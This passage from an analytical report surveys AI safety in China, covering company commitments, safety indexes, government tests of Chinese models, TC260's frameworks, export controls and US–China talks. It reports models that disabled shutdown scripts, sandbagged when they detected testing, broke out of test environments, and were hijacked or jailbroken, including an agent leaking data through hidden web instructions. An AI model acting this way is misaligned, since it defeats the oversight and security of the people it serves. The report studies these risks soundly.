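Some of the debate on AI risk in China continues without foreign researchers. Labenz could find no English-language coverage of the Tsinghua hub's opening, only the university's announcement in Chinese. In July 2024, Xinhua, the state news agency, published an article on AI agents that might deceive people and escape their control. The party newspaper *People's Daily* ran a page of expert essays on overseeing AI that November. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, the chief executive of the start-up Baichuan said human-level AI could, like nuclear bombs, cause human extinction, a comparison that seems unlikely to have been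 meant as advertising. Writing safety papers for years also takes a researcher much more effort than signing a statement.

The evidence about companies and regulators is less encouraging. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) draws on private conversations around that year's Shanghai conference. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society found that leading laboratories treated safety as complying with rules, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Yet a leading safety researcher joked to Paul Triolo, another contributor, that Xi's public speech "could have been written by me".

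Graylin's sources were anonymous, and laboratory staff who wanted more chips had a reason to complain that American restrictions left them too little computing power for safety tests. Still, we would expect this contrast between public and private talk if the public talk were a performance. The contrast supports the sceptics' view of some companies and officials better than their view of academic researchers, who have built careers on the subject. Chinese participants also have doubts about the meetings. In Tsinghua CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast that Xiao hosted with two scholars and a director from Alibaba's research institute, one segment was about whether Track 2 dialogue was "merely talking".

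### Where the debate stops

Chinese researchers can criticise Chinese AI. Concordia publishes safety scores in Chinese and English for 47 Chinese and foreign models, and the Chinese models generally do worse than the best American ones. State bodies are more cautious about naming companies. CAICT, the industry ministry's testing body, found serious risks in Chinese models but kept most results anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026).

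The subjects Chinese and foreign scientists agree on have little to do with the party. The red lines forbid AI systems from seeking power, but they don't limit how a government may use AI to stay in power. The main recommendations from Venice and Shanghai don't mention surveillance or censorship either. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* records that American officials raised surveillance and human rights with their Chinese counterparts at the 2024 talks. Scientists who want to keep meeting have good reason to avoid these subjects, and their silence may be one condition of Chinese participation.

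China's research institutions narrow the debate further. In the United States, a few people with an unpopular idea and one rich donor can start a non-profit and work on the idea for years. Much of the Western AI safety field began this way. Labenz found no comparable sector in China, where most AI safety research takes place in universities and depends on academic careers. He asked one professor who had published widely on AI safety whether colleagues had read *AI 2027*, an American scenario about a race to build superhuman AI. The professor said no, because it was "too political".

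Even technical discussion carries some risk. Xiao complains that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet, and wants venues in third countries where they can disagree without endangering their future travel or their institutions. She doesn't say which government they have to fear, but they have reason to fear both, since Washington is suspicious of Chinese AI and Beijing restricts foreign travel by leading AI staff. Xiao also criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda for the renewed official talks, which she says leaves the United States to shape many of the topics. Here she urges officials to pursue their stated aims more effectively, but doesn't question their authority.

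None of this is political liberalisation. More Chinese people can now discuss whether a model might deceive its developers, but they have no new protection if they ask whether the police should use it. Contact could also spread the party's idea of safety abroad. HRIC (2026), a monthly report by the group Human Rights in China, warns that China's growing role in writing international rules could make political censorship look like an ordinary part of AI safety.

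## Have Chinese AI companies taken up shared safety practices?

Chinese scientists can recommend safety tests, but the companies that build the models decide whether to run the tests and whether a bad result delays a release. Foreign organisations have tried to bring those companies into shared schemes since at least 2018. That year, Baidu became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that American technology companies had set up to discuss responsible practice. Baidu left in 2020, as relations between the United States and China worsened. Membership had not required Baidu to test its models, so leaving probably had little effect on its products. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were much more demanding.

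### The Seoul and December 2024 commitments

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had 16 original signatories, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Zhipu (Z.ai) was the only Chinese one. The organisers had wanted more Chinese signatories. Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) reports that they approached Chinese companies before the summit because an agreement on frontier AI would be of limited use without one of the two leading countries. Two more Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed later.

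Seventeen companies signed the Chinese pledge on AI *anquan* in December 2024, including all three Seoul signatories as well as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and iFlytek. The AI Industry Alliance, which takes guidance from the industry ministry and works closely with CAICT, organised the pledge. The table compares the Seoul text with the Chinese one as Singer and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describe it.

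| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for "severe and novel threats" | Safety and security testing, such as red-teaming |
| Transparency | Publish a safety framework, report each model's abilities and limits, and share more with governments in confidence | Be more open and allow outside oversight |
| Risk thresholds | State which severe risks would be intolerable, with examples, and monitor how close a model is | Set up processes to identify and reduce risks, with less emphasis on thresholds |
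| Promise not to deploy | Withhold a model if safeguards can't keep its risks below the thresholds | None in either description |
| Staff | Assign roles and enough resources | Fund a dedicated safety team |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights | More detailed measures for data and infrastructure |
| Open-source models | No separate clause | Take appropriate safety measures |

The most important omission is the promise Seoul signatories made, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Without it, a company can test a model, find something alarming and release it anyway without breaking a commitment. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to encourage AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. The Seoul promise is looser than it sounds, because each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether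 its safeguards are good enough.

Foreign engagement probably supplied much of the content of the Chinese commitments. They resemble the Seoul text, and Singer found that some of the wording is identical. A follow-up exercise that few foreigners would notice provides better evidence. CAICT, a Chinese state body, asked the signatories to send details of their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025, and referred them to two of the best-known American safety frameworks, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

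The Chinese state probably had more influence on the companies' decisions to sign. Most of them had stayed out of the Seoul commitments, then seven months later signed a similar text from an alliance under a Chinese ministry. They also had a practical reason to sign, because they could expect the pledge to foreshadow regulation. Singer notes that the alliance's work on an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020 later formed a basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

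CnAISDA reissued the commitments at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025. AI Frontiers describes the changes as small, with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks. DeepSeek, which had signed the first version, did not sign this one.

### Who has published a safety framework?

The Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their frameworks. That March, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, included frameworks from 12 companies. The Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had not published one, and neither had Mistral of France, the American start-up Inflection AI or the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. After the Shanghai conference that summer, AI Frontiers found that the Chinese signatories had still not kept their promise.

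Little had changed a year later. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, found no published framework from Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek. The institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, did not assess MiniMax or 01.AI. By then Z.ai was 16 months late with its framework. A company can write one without giving up any product, so the delay suggests that Z.ai valued signing more than complying.

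A state-backed laboratory has come much closer to what the Seoul commitments describe. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published a framework covering seven kinds of danger, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, and AI systems that copy themselves. It sets two limits for each:

- Below the yellow line, a developer may deploy a model normally and keep monitoring it.
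- Between the yellow and red lines, the developer must add safeguards and control who uses the model.
- Above the red line, the developer must suspend development or deployment.

No model crossed a red line in the first round of tests. Engagement is the best explanation for this framework. AI Frontiers says Chinese evaluators had previously paid little attention to several of these dangers, and that the laboratory ran its tests with the British AI safety institute's software. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, remarked that the laboratory's methods and choice of risks closely matched British and American work. But the laboratory has no power over what Alibaba or DeepSeek releases.

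Staff at the large companies evidently know about safety thresholds. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a November report for China's World Internet Conference, lists contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax. For dangers that are widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing systems against preset thresholds before deployment and keeping the ability to shut them down. These recommendations fill a gap in the December 2024 commitments, but the report does not represent the companies' official positions. One of its three leaders works at the University of Cambridge, so contact with foreign researchers again played a part in the drafting.

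Western companies have a better record than Chinese ones of publishing safety frameworks, but how well they keep to them is worrying. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies worldwide with frameworks by November 2025. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Some had made the promise depend on what competitors did. A Chinese company that copied American practice now would therefore adopt a weaker norm than the one American companies accepted in Seoul. It could also cite its competitors' retreat as a reason to promise nothing.

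### How outsiders rate the companies

The Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, and averaged their grades. The experts included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. An overall score of 4.0 is an A.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
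|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

The three Chinese companies did worst on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities. They had not improved since the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which Z.ai and DeepSeek each got a D and Alibaba a D-. That edition did note that Z.ai had begun to share more about how it assesses risk. Z.ai also answered the institute's survey in 2026, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Z.ai sells to developers abroad, so it has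 more reason to care about its score on a foreign index than a company that sells only in China.

The index attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation, and recommends that they do more safety work of their own. Regulation may therefore be the main reason Z.ai and Alibaba finish ahead of xAI. The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a developer that tests carefully but publishes nothing will do badly. Mistral also complained to Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own controls.

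### What tests of the models found

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after its release in June 2026. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers.

CAISI first gave the model 30 openly malicious requests, such as for help with sabotage. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). CAISI then set it ten tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack, with up to 300 turns for each, and it never refused. The safeguards apparently responded to obvious malice rather than the dangerous work itself. GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

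The hijacking results were more encouraging. CAISI tried to hijack GLM-5.2 with 31 public attacks that hide instructions in emails, calendar entries or documents, and none worked. The model held out longer against custom-made attacks than other open-weight models, though not as long as closed American ones. Z.ai had published no results of its own on hijacking, safeguards or cyber ability, so customers had to rely on the US government for this information.

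Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, did no better on safeguards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to break into a simulated company network when British and American government testers told it to. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, and it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. No one was defending the simulated network, so the test doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

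China's own testers have found similar problems. ChinAI reports that CAICT tested 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and rated the risk "controllable" for one, low for three, medium for nine and high for two. It also found that adversarial prompts raised one Chinese model's rate of harmful answers by 200 per cent. In evaluations by a state-affiliated think tank, most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI. CAICT usually keeps its results anonymous, which weakens any effect on reputation because customers can't tell which models did badly.

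These tests are becoming more relevant to severe risks. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, the Chinese law professor Zhang Linghan says Chinese rules on frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and quick reporting to the government. Developers who red-team regularly are therefore doing more than the rules require, whatever their reasons.

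Concordia's risk monitor tracks Chinese and foreign models and scores them on a Risk Index in four areas. *10 key insights*, an early summary of the results, reports that the highest score any model had reached rose within a year by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biological risks, 17 per cent for chemical risks and 50 per cent for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk throughout. Models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax had early spikes in risk in some areas and then improved.

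The improvement has been uneven. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were getting better while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed an important threshold. The August results came from a new version of the monitor, which may explain part of the increase.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

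On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for about two weeks. The company had trained the model to find security flaws and said its abilities "create clear dual-use risks", according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Selected security partners would try the model first while Z.ai finished its assessment and strengthened the safeguards. The most sensitive functions would stay limited to verified users.

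Gabriel Wagner of Concordia told the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release. Z.ai released the weights on the evening of 28 August, as planned. The licence requires a safety review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to sell access to the model, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. A small criminal group would therefore not need a review.

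The safeguards were weak when Anthropic's researchers tested them a month later. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past them in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, depending on the test. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and ran the tests itself, so a neutral tester might get different figures. But CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2 did not refuse to develop attacks, and two weeks was plausibly too short to fix this.

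Z.ai gave something up by delaying, and no other Chinese developer has come as close to the kind of sacrifice that would show real acceptance of a safety norm. But Z.ai named the release date before it had finished testing, when a company applying a threshold could not yet have known that its model would pass.

Concern for its commercial reputation explains Z.ai's staged release better than persuasion does. Z.ai had listed its shares in Hong Kong in January and was winning customers among Western programmers. Its announcement echoed the language of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for giving its own hacking-capable model only to selected organisations, while presenting Z.ai as the more open alternative. Z.ai was copying a respected competitor to gain status, and it didn't need a meeting to do so because Anthropic had described its scheme in public.

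Regulators may have contributed. The research firm Trivium China argues that the commerce ministry's reported talks with developers in July could change how Chinese companies release weights. But Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not consider the open release of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. If GLM-5.3 had alarmed them, they could have asked for much more than two weeks.

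Two other companies took safety measures in the autumn. Concordia reported in October that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's use for cyber offence and that ByteDance had a new safety department. Moonshot's change came three months after the British and American test, so foreign scrutiny may have caused it. But by then Z.ai had set an example at home, and the US Treasury secretary had threatened sanctions over distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger one's outputs. Timing alone cannot separate these influences. For ByteDance, pressure from Beijing is at least as likely an explanation as foreign example, since it was one of the companies that officials called in that July. A safety department is also easy to create, and its value will depend on whether it can stop a release.

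### Why open weights make safeguards harder to keep

Most leading Chinese developers release at least some of their models as open weights, which limits what any safety promise can achieve. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for suspicious use, block requests, ban customers and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer permanently loses these options once others have the weights. The developer can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before release, but someone with the weights can often reverse that training easily. Z.ai acknowledged that it would not control how people changed or used GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Likewise, any new limit on Moonshot's Kimi service will not affect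 copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

A sound threshold for an open-weight model would therefore have to be based on how dangerous the model is after someone has removed its safeguards. The Seoul commitments don't explicitly require this. Their security clauses concern unreleased weights, so they offer little guidance to a company that plans to release its weights. The December 2024 commitments do mention open-source models, but the "appropriate" measures they call for could mean almost anything.

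Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders some time to prepare. AISI estimated the lag in cyber ability at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3. So an American company that restricts a dangerous model may delay wide access to similar abilities by only about half a year, unless Chinese developers and other open-weight companies also restrict theirs.

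There are still good reasons to publish weights. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model and rely on it not to change, and safety researchers can study it closely. When one of OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards had stopped American models from helping. A rule against all powerful open models would have made that investigation harder.

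Moonshot may decide whether to keep publishing its model weights based on revenue rather than safety. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that, according to Moonshot staff, the research team preferred open release while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed models. If Moonshot stops publishing its weights, its safeguards will be easier to enforce, but the change would not show that it acted for safety reasons unless it also published the test result that led to the decision.

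## Have Chinese government rules on AI moved towards foreign ones?

Chinese developers can drop safety promises they find inconvenient, as several American companies have, but government rules would be harder to escape. Since 2024, Chinese state bodies have come to describe severe AI risks much as foreign governments and laboratories do. They have been slower to require developers to act on those risks, and the documents most like foreign ones are mostly guidance.

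| Document | Date | Status | Bearing on severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Guidance | Lists risks and suggests countermeasures |
| TC260's emergency response guidelines | September 2025 | Guidance | Sort AI incidents by type and severity |
| Cybersecurity Law amendment | In force from January 2026 | Binding law | Adds no new duties for AI developers |
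| AI ethics review measures | 2026 | Binding ministry rules, on trial | Require review of ethically risky projects |
| Supreme People's Court opinion | Autumn 2026 | Guidance to judges | Expects more care as systems become more autonomous |
| AI export controls | October 2026 | Draft, binding once adopted | Would ban or restrict some dangerous technology |

### Three versions of TC260's framework

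TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, has published a new version of its framework every September since 2024. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for Europe, provides the committee's own English text of the first, *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). In it, TC260 warned that AI could make it easier for non-experts to build nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, or to find software flaws and attack them automatically. It also warned that a future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. The newsletter AI Safety in China called this the country's first such framework to treat frontier risks in any depth. But the warning about control was one sentence in the part on ethics, and it described only a future possibility.

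In 2025, version 2.0 of the framework made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. It also called for more agreement on dealing with the danger jointly, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). SESEC lists a system for grading risks among the main changes. Sheehan and Singer found that the new version gave more attention to weapons misuse and the abuse of open-source models, but that its countermeasures for open models were weak. TC260 also kept its emphasis on risks from AI-generated content.

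In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), loss of control is no longer only a problem for the future. The drafters write that AI already shows signs of improving itself, and that people may not be able to foresee or control where this leads. They cite industry reports of three kinds of behaviour:

- Models refused to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script.
- Models recognised that they were being tested and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done.
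- Models broke out of a test environment to raise their scores and intruded into real outside systems.

TC260's concerns about cyberattacks changed in a similar way. In 2024 it worried about people using AI to attack networks. It now also worries that an AI agent given a legitimate task might, without being told to, attack a system to complete the task.

Progress on biological risks is harder to see. The government's arms control white paper of late 2025 discussed AI and dual-use chemicals but, Concordia AI noted, no other way AI could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. According to a September 2026 headline in *AI Safety in China*, the AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and biological risks.

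### What resembles foreign texts

The first version of TC260's text appeared ten months after the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and problems of control. It more closely matches the five red lines from the International Dialogues' Beijing meeting, held six months before it appeared. It includes four of them, and the 2026 version covers the fifth, deception. But Chinese scientists helped write the red lines, so the resemblance shows the influence of a joint text more than of a purely foreign one.

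The three reported behaviours in version 3.0 are better evidence of foreign influence. The first matches tests of OpenAI models that Palisade Research, an American group, published in 2025, and the third closely resembles the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face. A committee supervised by China's internet censor now justifies its concern partly with what foreigners found in foreign models, though it could have learned of this just by reading published reports.

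Foreign governments have gone further than China in turning these concerns into legal duties. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) lists California's Senate Bill 53 among recent legal texts that address loss of control. That law, which has no national equivalent in China, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

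### What the binding rules require

The amended Cybersecurity Law, the most authoritative of the new texts, commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring. AI Safety in China describes it as mainly a policy signal, because it creates no new obligations for developers and doesn't directly address misuse such as cyberattacks. The emergency response guidelines are more practical. They set out how organisations should classify and respond to AI incidents, but they don't explicitly cover frontier risks.

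The ethics review measures do require risky projects to go before a committee. They build on general rules for scientific research from 2023, which require outside experts to carry out a second review of highly autonomous systems used where safety or health is at stake, and of algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. A foreign safety researcher would recognise the first category, while the second comes from the party's concern with political stability.

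Courts may put more pressure on companies than any of these documents do. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports a Supreme People's Court opinion on AI liability. Someone harmed by generative AI software must show that the provider was at fault. But according to the official commentary, developers and providers must take more care with more autonomous systems, and the standard is stricter for robots. A company that ignored TC260's warnings about agents might find it harder to argue that it had been careful, although no court has yet tested this.

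The AI safety working group that TC260 set up on 20 March 2026 is the body most likely to produce detailed requirements. Chinese regulators can use standards to judge whether a company has met its legal duties, as they do with the content tests for chatbots. Zhou Bowen, whose Shanghai AI Laboratory had already borrowed heavily from British and American testing, chairs the group. At the group's first meeting, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's test results. His four deputies come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, CAICT, a police research institute and a state centre that evaluates IT security.

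The priorities TC260 published in April were closer to the deputies' usual work. According to Concordia AI, they include agents, safeguards, personal data and chatbots that imitate people. None is specifically about weapons or loss of control.

### Export controls

In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on AI, biomedicine and solar power. The rules would ban exports of 14 technologies and restrict exports of 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The bans would cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and agents built for defence or critical infrastructure. The restrictions would cover models that have at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters,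 according to Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026).

Part of the draft deals directly with a severe risk. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that it would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software vulnerabilities. Eight days after the ministries published the draft, Moonshot announced it had removed cyber-related data from the training of its next open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company said it did not want to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The draft is therefore another possible reason for Moonshot's restraint, alongside foreign tests and Z.ai's example.

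The American government controlled AI models first. In June 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Commerce Department for the first time treated an AI model itself as a controlled item and counted giving someone access to the model as an export. China's draft also treats models as controlled items, but it exempts access through a programming interface. The exemption also covers websites and apps, according to an explanation from an account affiliated with state television, summarised in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

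One safety argument for that exemption is that developers keep control of the models they host themselves. But the exemption also lets Chinese companies keep selling to foreigners while the technology stays under Beijing's control. Officials were consulting companies about limits by July, a month after the American move, which suggests the revision was a response to it. The commerce ministry, however, calls the revision routine and says it isn't aimed at any country. If officials were responding to Washington, this convergence came more from rivalry than from engagement.

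Early signs suggest that the controls won't end open release. The same account said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, and that companies could continue selling "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*).

### How China got an AI safety institute

CnAISDA is the clearest case of China adopting a foreign type of institution. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese sources. They trace it to a few Chinese scientists who worried about advanced AI in the late 2010s. Invitations to the Bletchley summit and to sign an American non-profit's 2023 statement on extinction risk gave those concerns more standing in China. When Britain and the United States then founded AI safety institutes, a group with strong foreign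 connections set out to create a Chinese body that could talk to them. Its leading figures included Andrew Yao, Fu Ying and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet.

They launched it in February 2025 alongside the AI summit in Paris. At an event and in an English-language article, the founders presented it as China's version of an AI safety institute, which gave foreign institutes an obvious counterpart. The English name also puts "safety" before "development", while the Chinese name reverses the order and calls the body a research network. The Chinese name was probably more acceptable to a government that wanted faster growth from AI.

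Unlike the British and American institutes, CnAISDA doesn't test models itself, though several of its members do. It has no premises of its own, and its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. The government formed it by joining existing institutions together, which avoided choosing one of them as the national authority on AI safety. Another member, a research centre under the industry ministry, has little record in AI policy, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent industrial development.

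CnAISDA's main public achievement is its safety plenary in Shanghai in July 2025. The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the head of a centre under the state planning agency, IT之家 reported. CnAISDA has not obtained binding rules for frontier developers.

Singer and colleagues conclude that official backing for CnAISDA "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". They also think its founders are sincerely worried about catastrophic risk, and they see hints in a speech by Xi that the group was influencing the leadership. Officials may therefore have backed it both because the scientists persuaded them and because they wanted international status.

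If the officials mainly wanted status, their interest should fade once they have a better way to get it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that China's new international organisation, WAICO, would displace CnAISDA. In its 2026 principle on international cooperation, TC260 names WAICO, but not CnAISDA, as a platform to use.

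### Where the same words serve different aims

The phrase "human control" now appears in both Chinese and Western documents. During his visit to Washington in September 2026, Xi said that AI must stay under human control. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) recounts that in the same month China's foreign ministry dismissed a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive to slow frontier development as "fearmongering". The two positions are consistent if control means being able to switch a system off and find out who is responsible for it, but they conflict if control requires building more slowly, as some Western researchers think. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), most Chinese policymakers regard AI as powerful but governable.

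Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang made a similar case for safety in January 2025. Concordia AI quotes him comparing AI to a car on a motorway, whose driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. In a document about safety, TC260 likewise calls promoting innovation the first priority.

The Chinese texts also use the word "risk" more broadly than foreign ones. In the 2026 framework, TC260 lists foreign export controls as a danger to the AI supply chain, alongside flawed software components. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can't audit their safeguards, a fault that applies mainly to American products. When it describes attackers who trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, the harm it mentions is illegal information, which in China includes political speech. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory said in a commentary for the CAC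 on version 2.0 that the framework would protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

### Why the texts converged

Chinese officials clearly follow foreign work. A 2025 report by staff of CAICT, the industry ministry and the police ministry, among others, which ChinAI translated in part, cites a German study of jailbreaks, an international list of security flaws in language models and Stanford University's AI Index. Foreign research explains why TC260 wrote about self-copying models in 2024, before any such incident in China, but not why officials took the subject seriously. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* attributes that largely to advances in the technology, and also to groups inside China that raised the issue with leaders. In May 2026, the same speaker thought the leadership hadn't yet made up its mind.

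Domestic trouble better explains the recent interest in agents. In early 2026 many Chinese users installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a person's computer and accounts. The industry ministry warned of security risks through its vulnerability database on 5 February. In mid-March the national emergency team described how instructions hidden in web pages could make the agent leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security warned in a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the product's mascot, that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. TC260 drafted a guide to using the agent safely, and its 2026 framework has a nine-page appendix on managing agents.

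But Chinese standards bodies were already working on agents before OpenClaw, so the episode probably sped up that work. It can't have caused the 2024 warnings about weapons and loss of control.

The party's concern with control predates all of this. Tech Policy Press traces Xi's 2026 language about "security and controllability" to a security doctrine he set out in 2014. That concern made officials receptive to warnings about machines that disobey, and it explains why content and foreign supply chains appear on the same lists as rogue models. But the concern alone is too general to predict which technical dangers TC260 would choose. The wording is consistent with officials taking examples from foreign research but acting on them largely for the party's own reasons. If that is right, they will keep the parts of the foreign agenda that help them supervise AI, such as shutdown controls and incident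 reports, even if contact with foreigners declines. They have much less reason to adopt rules that would let outsiders check Chinese models or delay their release.

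## What have official talks between the United States and China on AI produced?

By early December 2026, talks between the United States and China on AI had produced a regular dialogue, a channel for reporting incidents and one clear statement of a position that both governments say they hold. They had not produced any rules, meaning requirements that the other side has some way to check.

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

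The first official talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at President Biden's National Security Council, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States sent leading technical experts, who explained which risks they thought the two countries shared. He says China sent diplomats, who complained about US export controls on AI chips. He concludes that China treats such talks as a way to catch up with American technology.

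Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, gives the Geneva meeting more credit, saying it "produced an agreement later that year" on human control of nuclear weapons. Concordia doesn't speak for the Chinese government, but it promotes international cooperation on AI safety, so it has a reason to see results. McGuire wants tighter export controls, so an account in which Chinese officials only wanted chips supports his argument.

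The two accounts can both be true, since diplomats could object to chip restrictions and still agree to a sentence about nuclear weapons. McGuire is probably right about Beijing's priorities, since his account matches what Geopolitechs reported about Chinese experts at the time.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that a human, not an AI, would always make any decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire calls this "a sensible and important step". It is only a statement, though, and neither government set up a way to check on the other. It also does not rule out other uses of AI in nuclear decisions, such as analysing warnings of an attack and recommending a response, as long as a person gives the order.

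It is uncertain whether the Geneva talks caused the agreement, since Concordia's only evidence is that the agreement came after them. The commitment also required little of either country, because neither president had any obvious wish to let AI start a nuclear war. McGuire thinks nuclear weapons are "likely a class of one", because he can't see either government giving up the advantages of AI in any other part of its armed forces. The Geneva talks may have helped officials agree on the wording, but they probably didn't change what either side intended to do.

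Then the official talks stopped for two years.

### Beijing, May 2026

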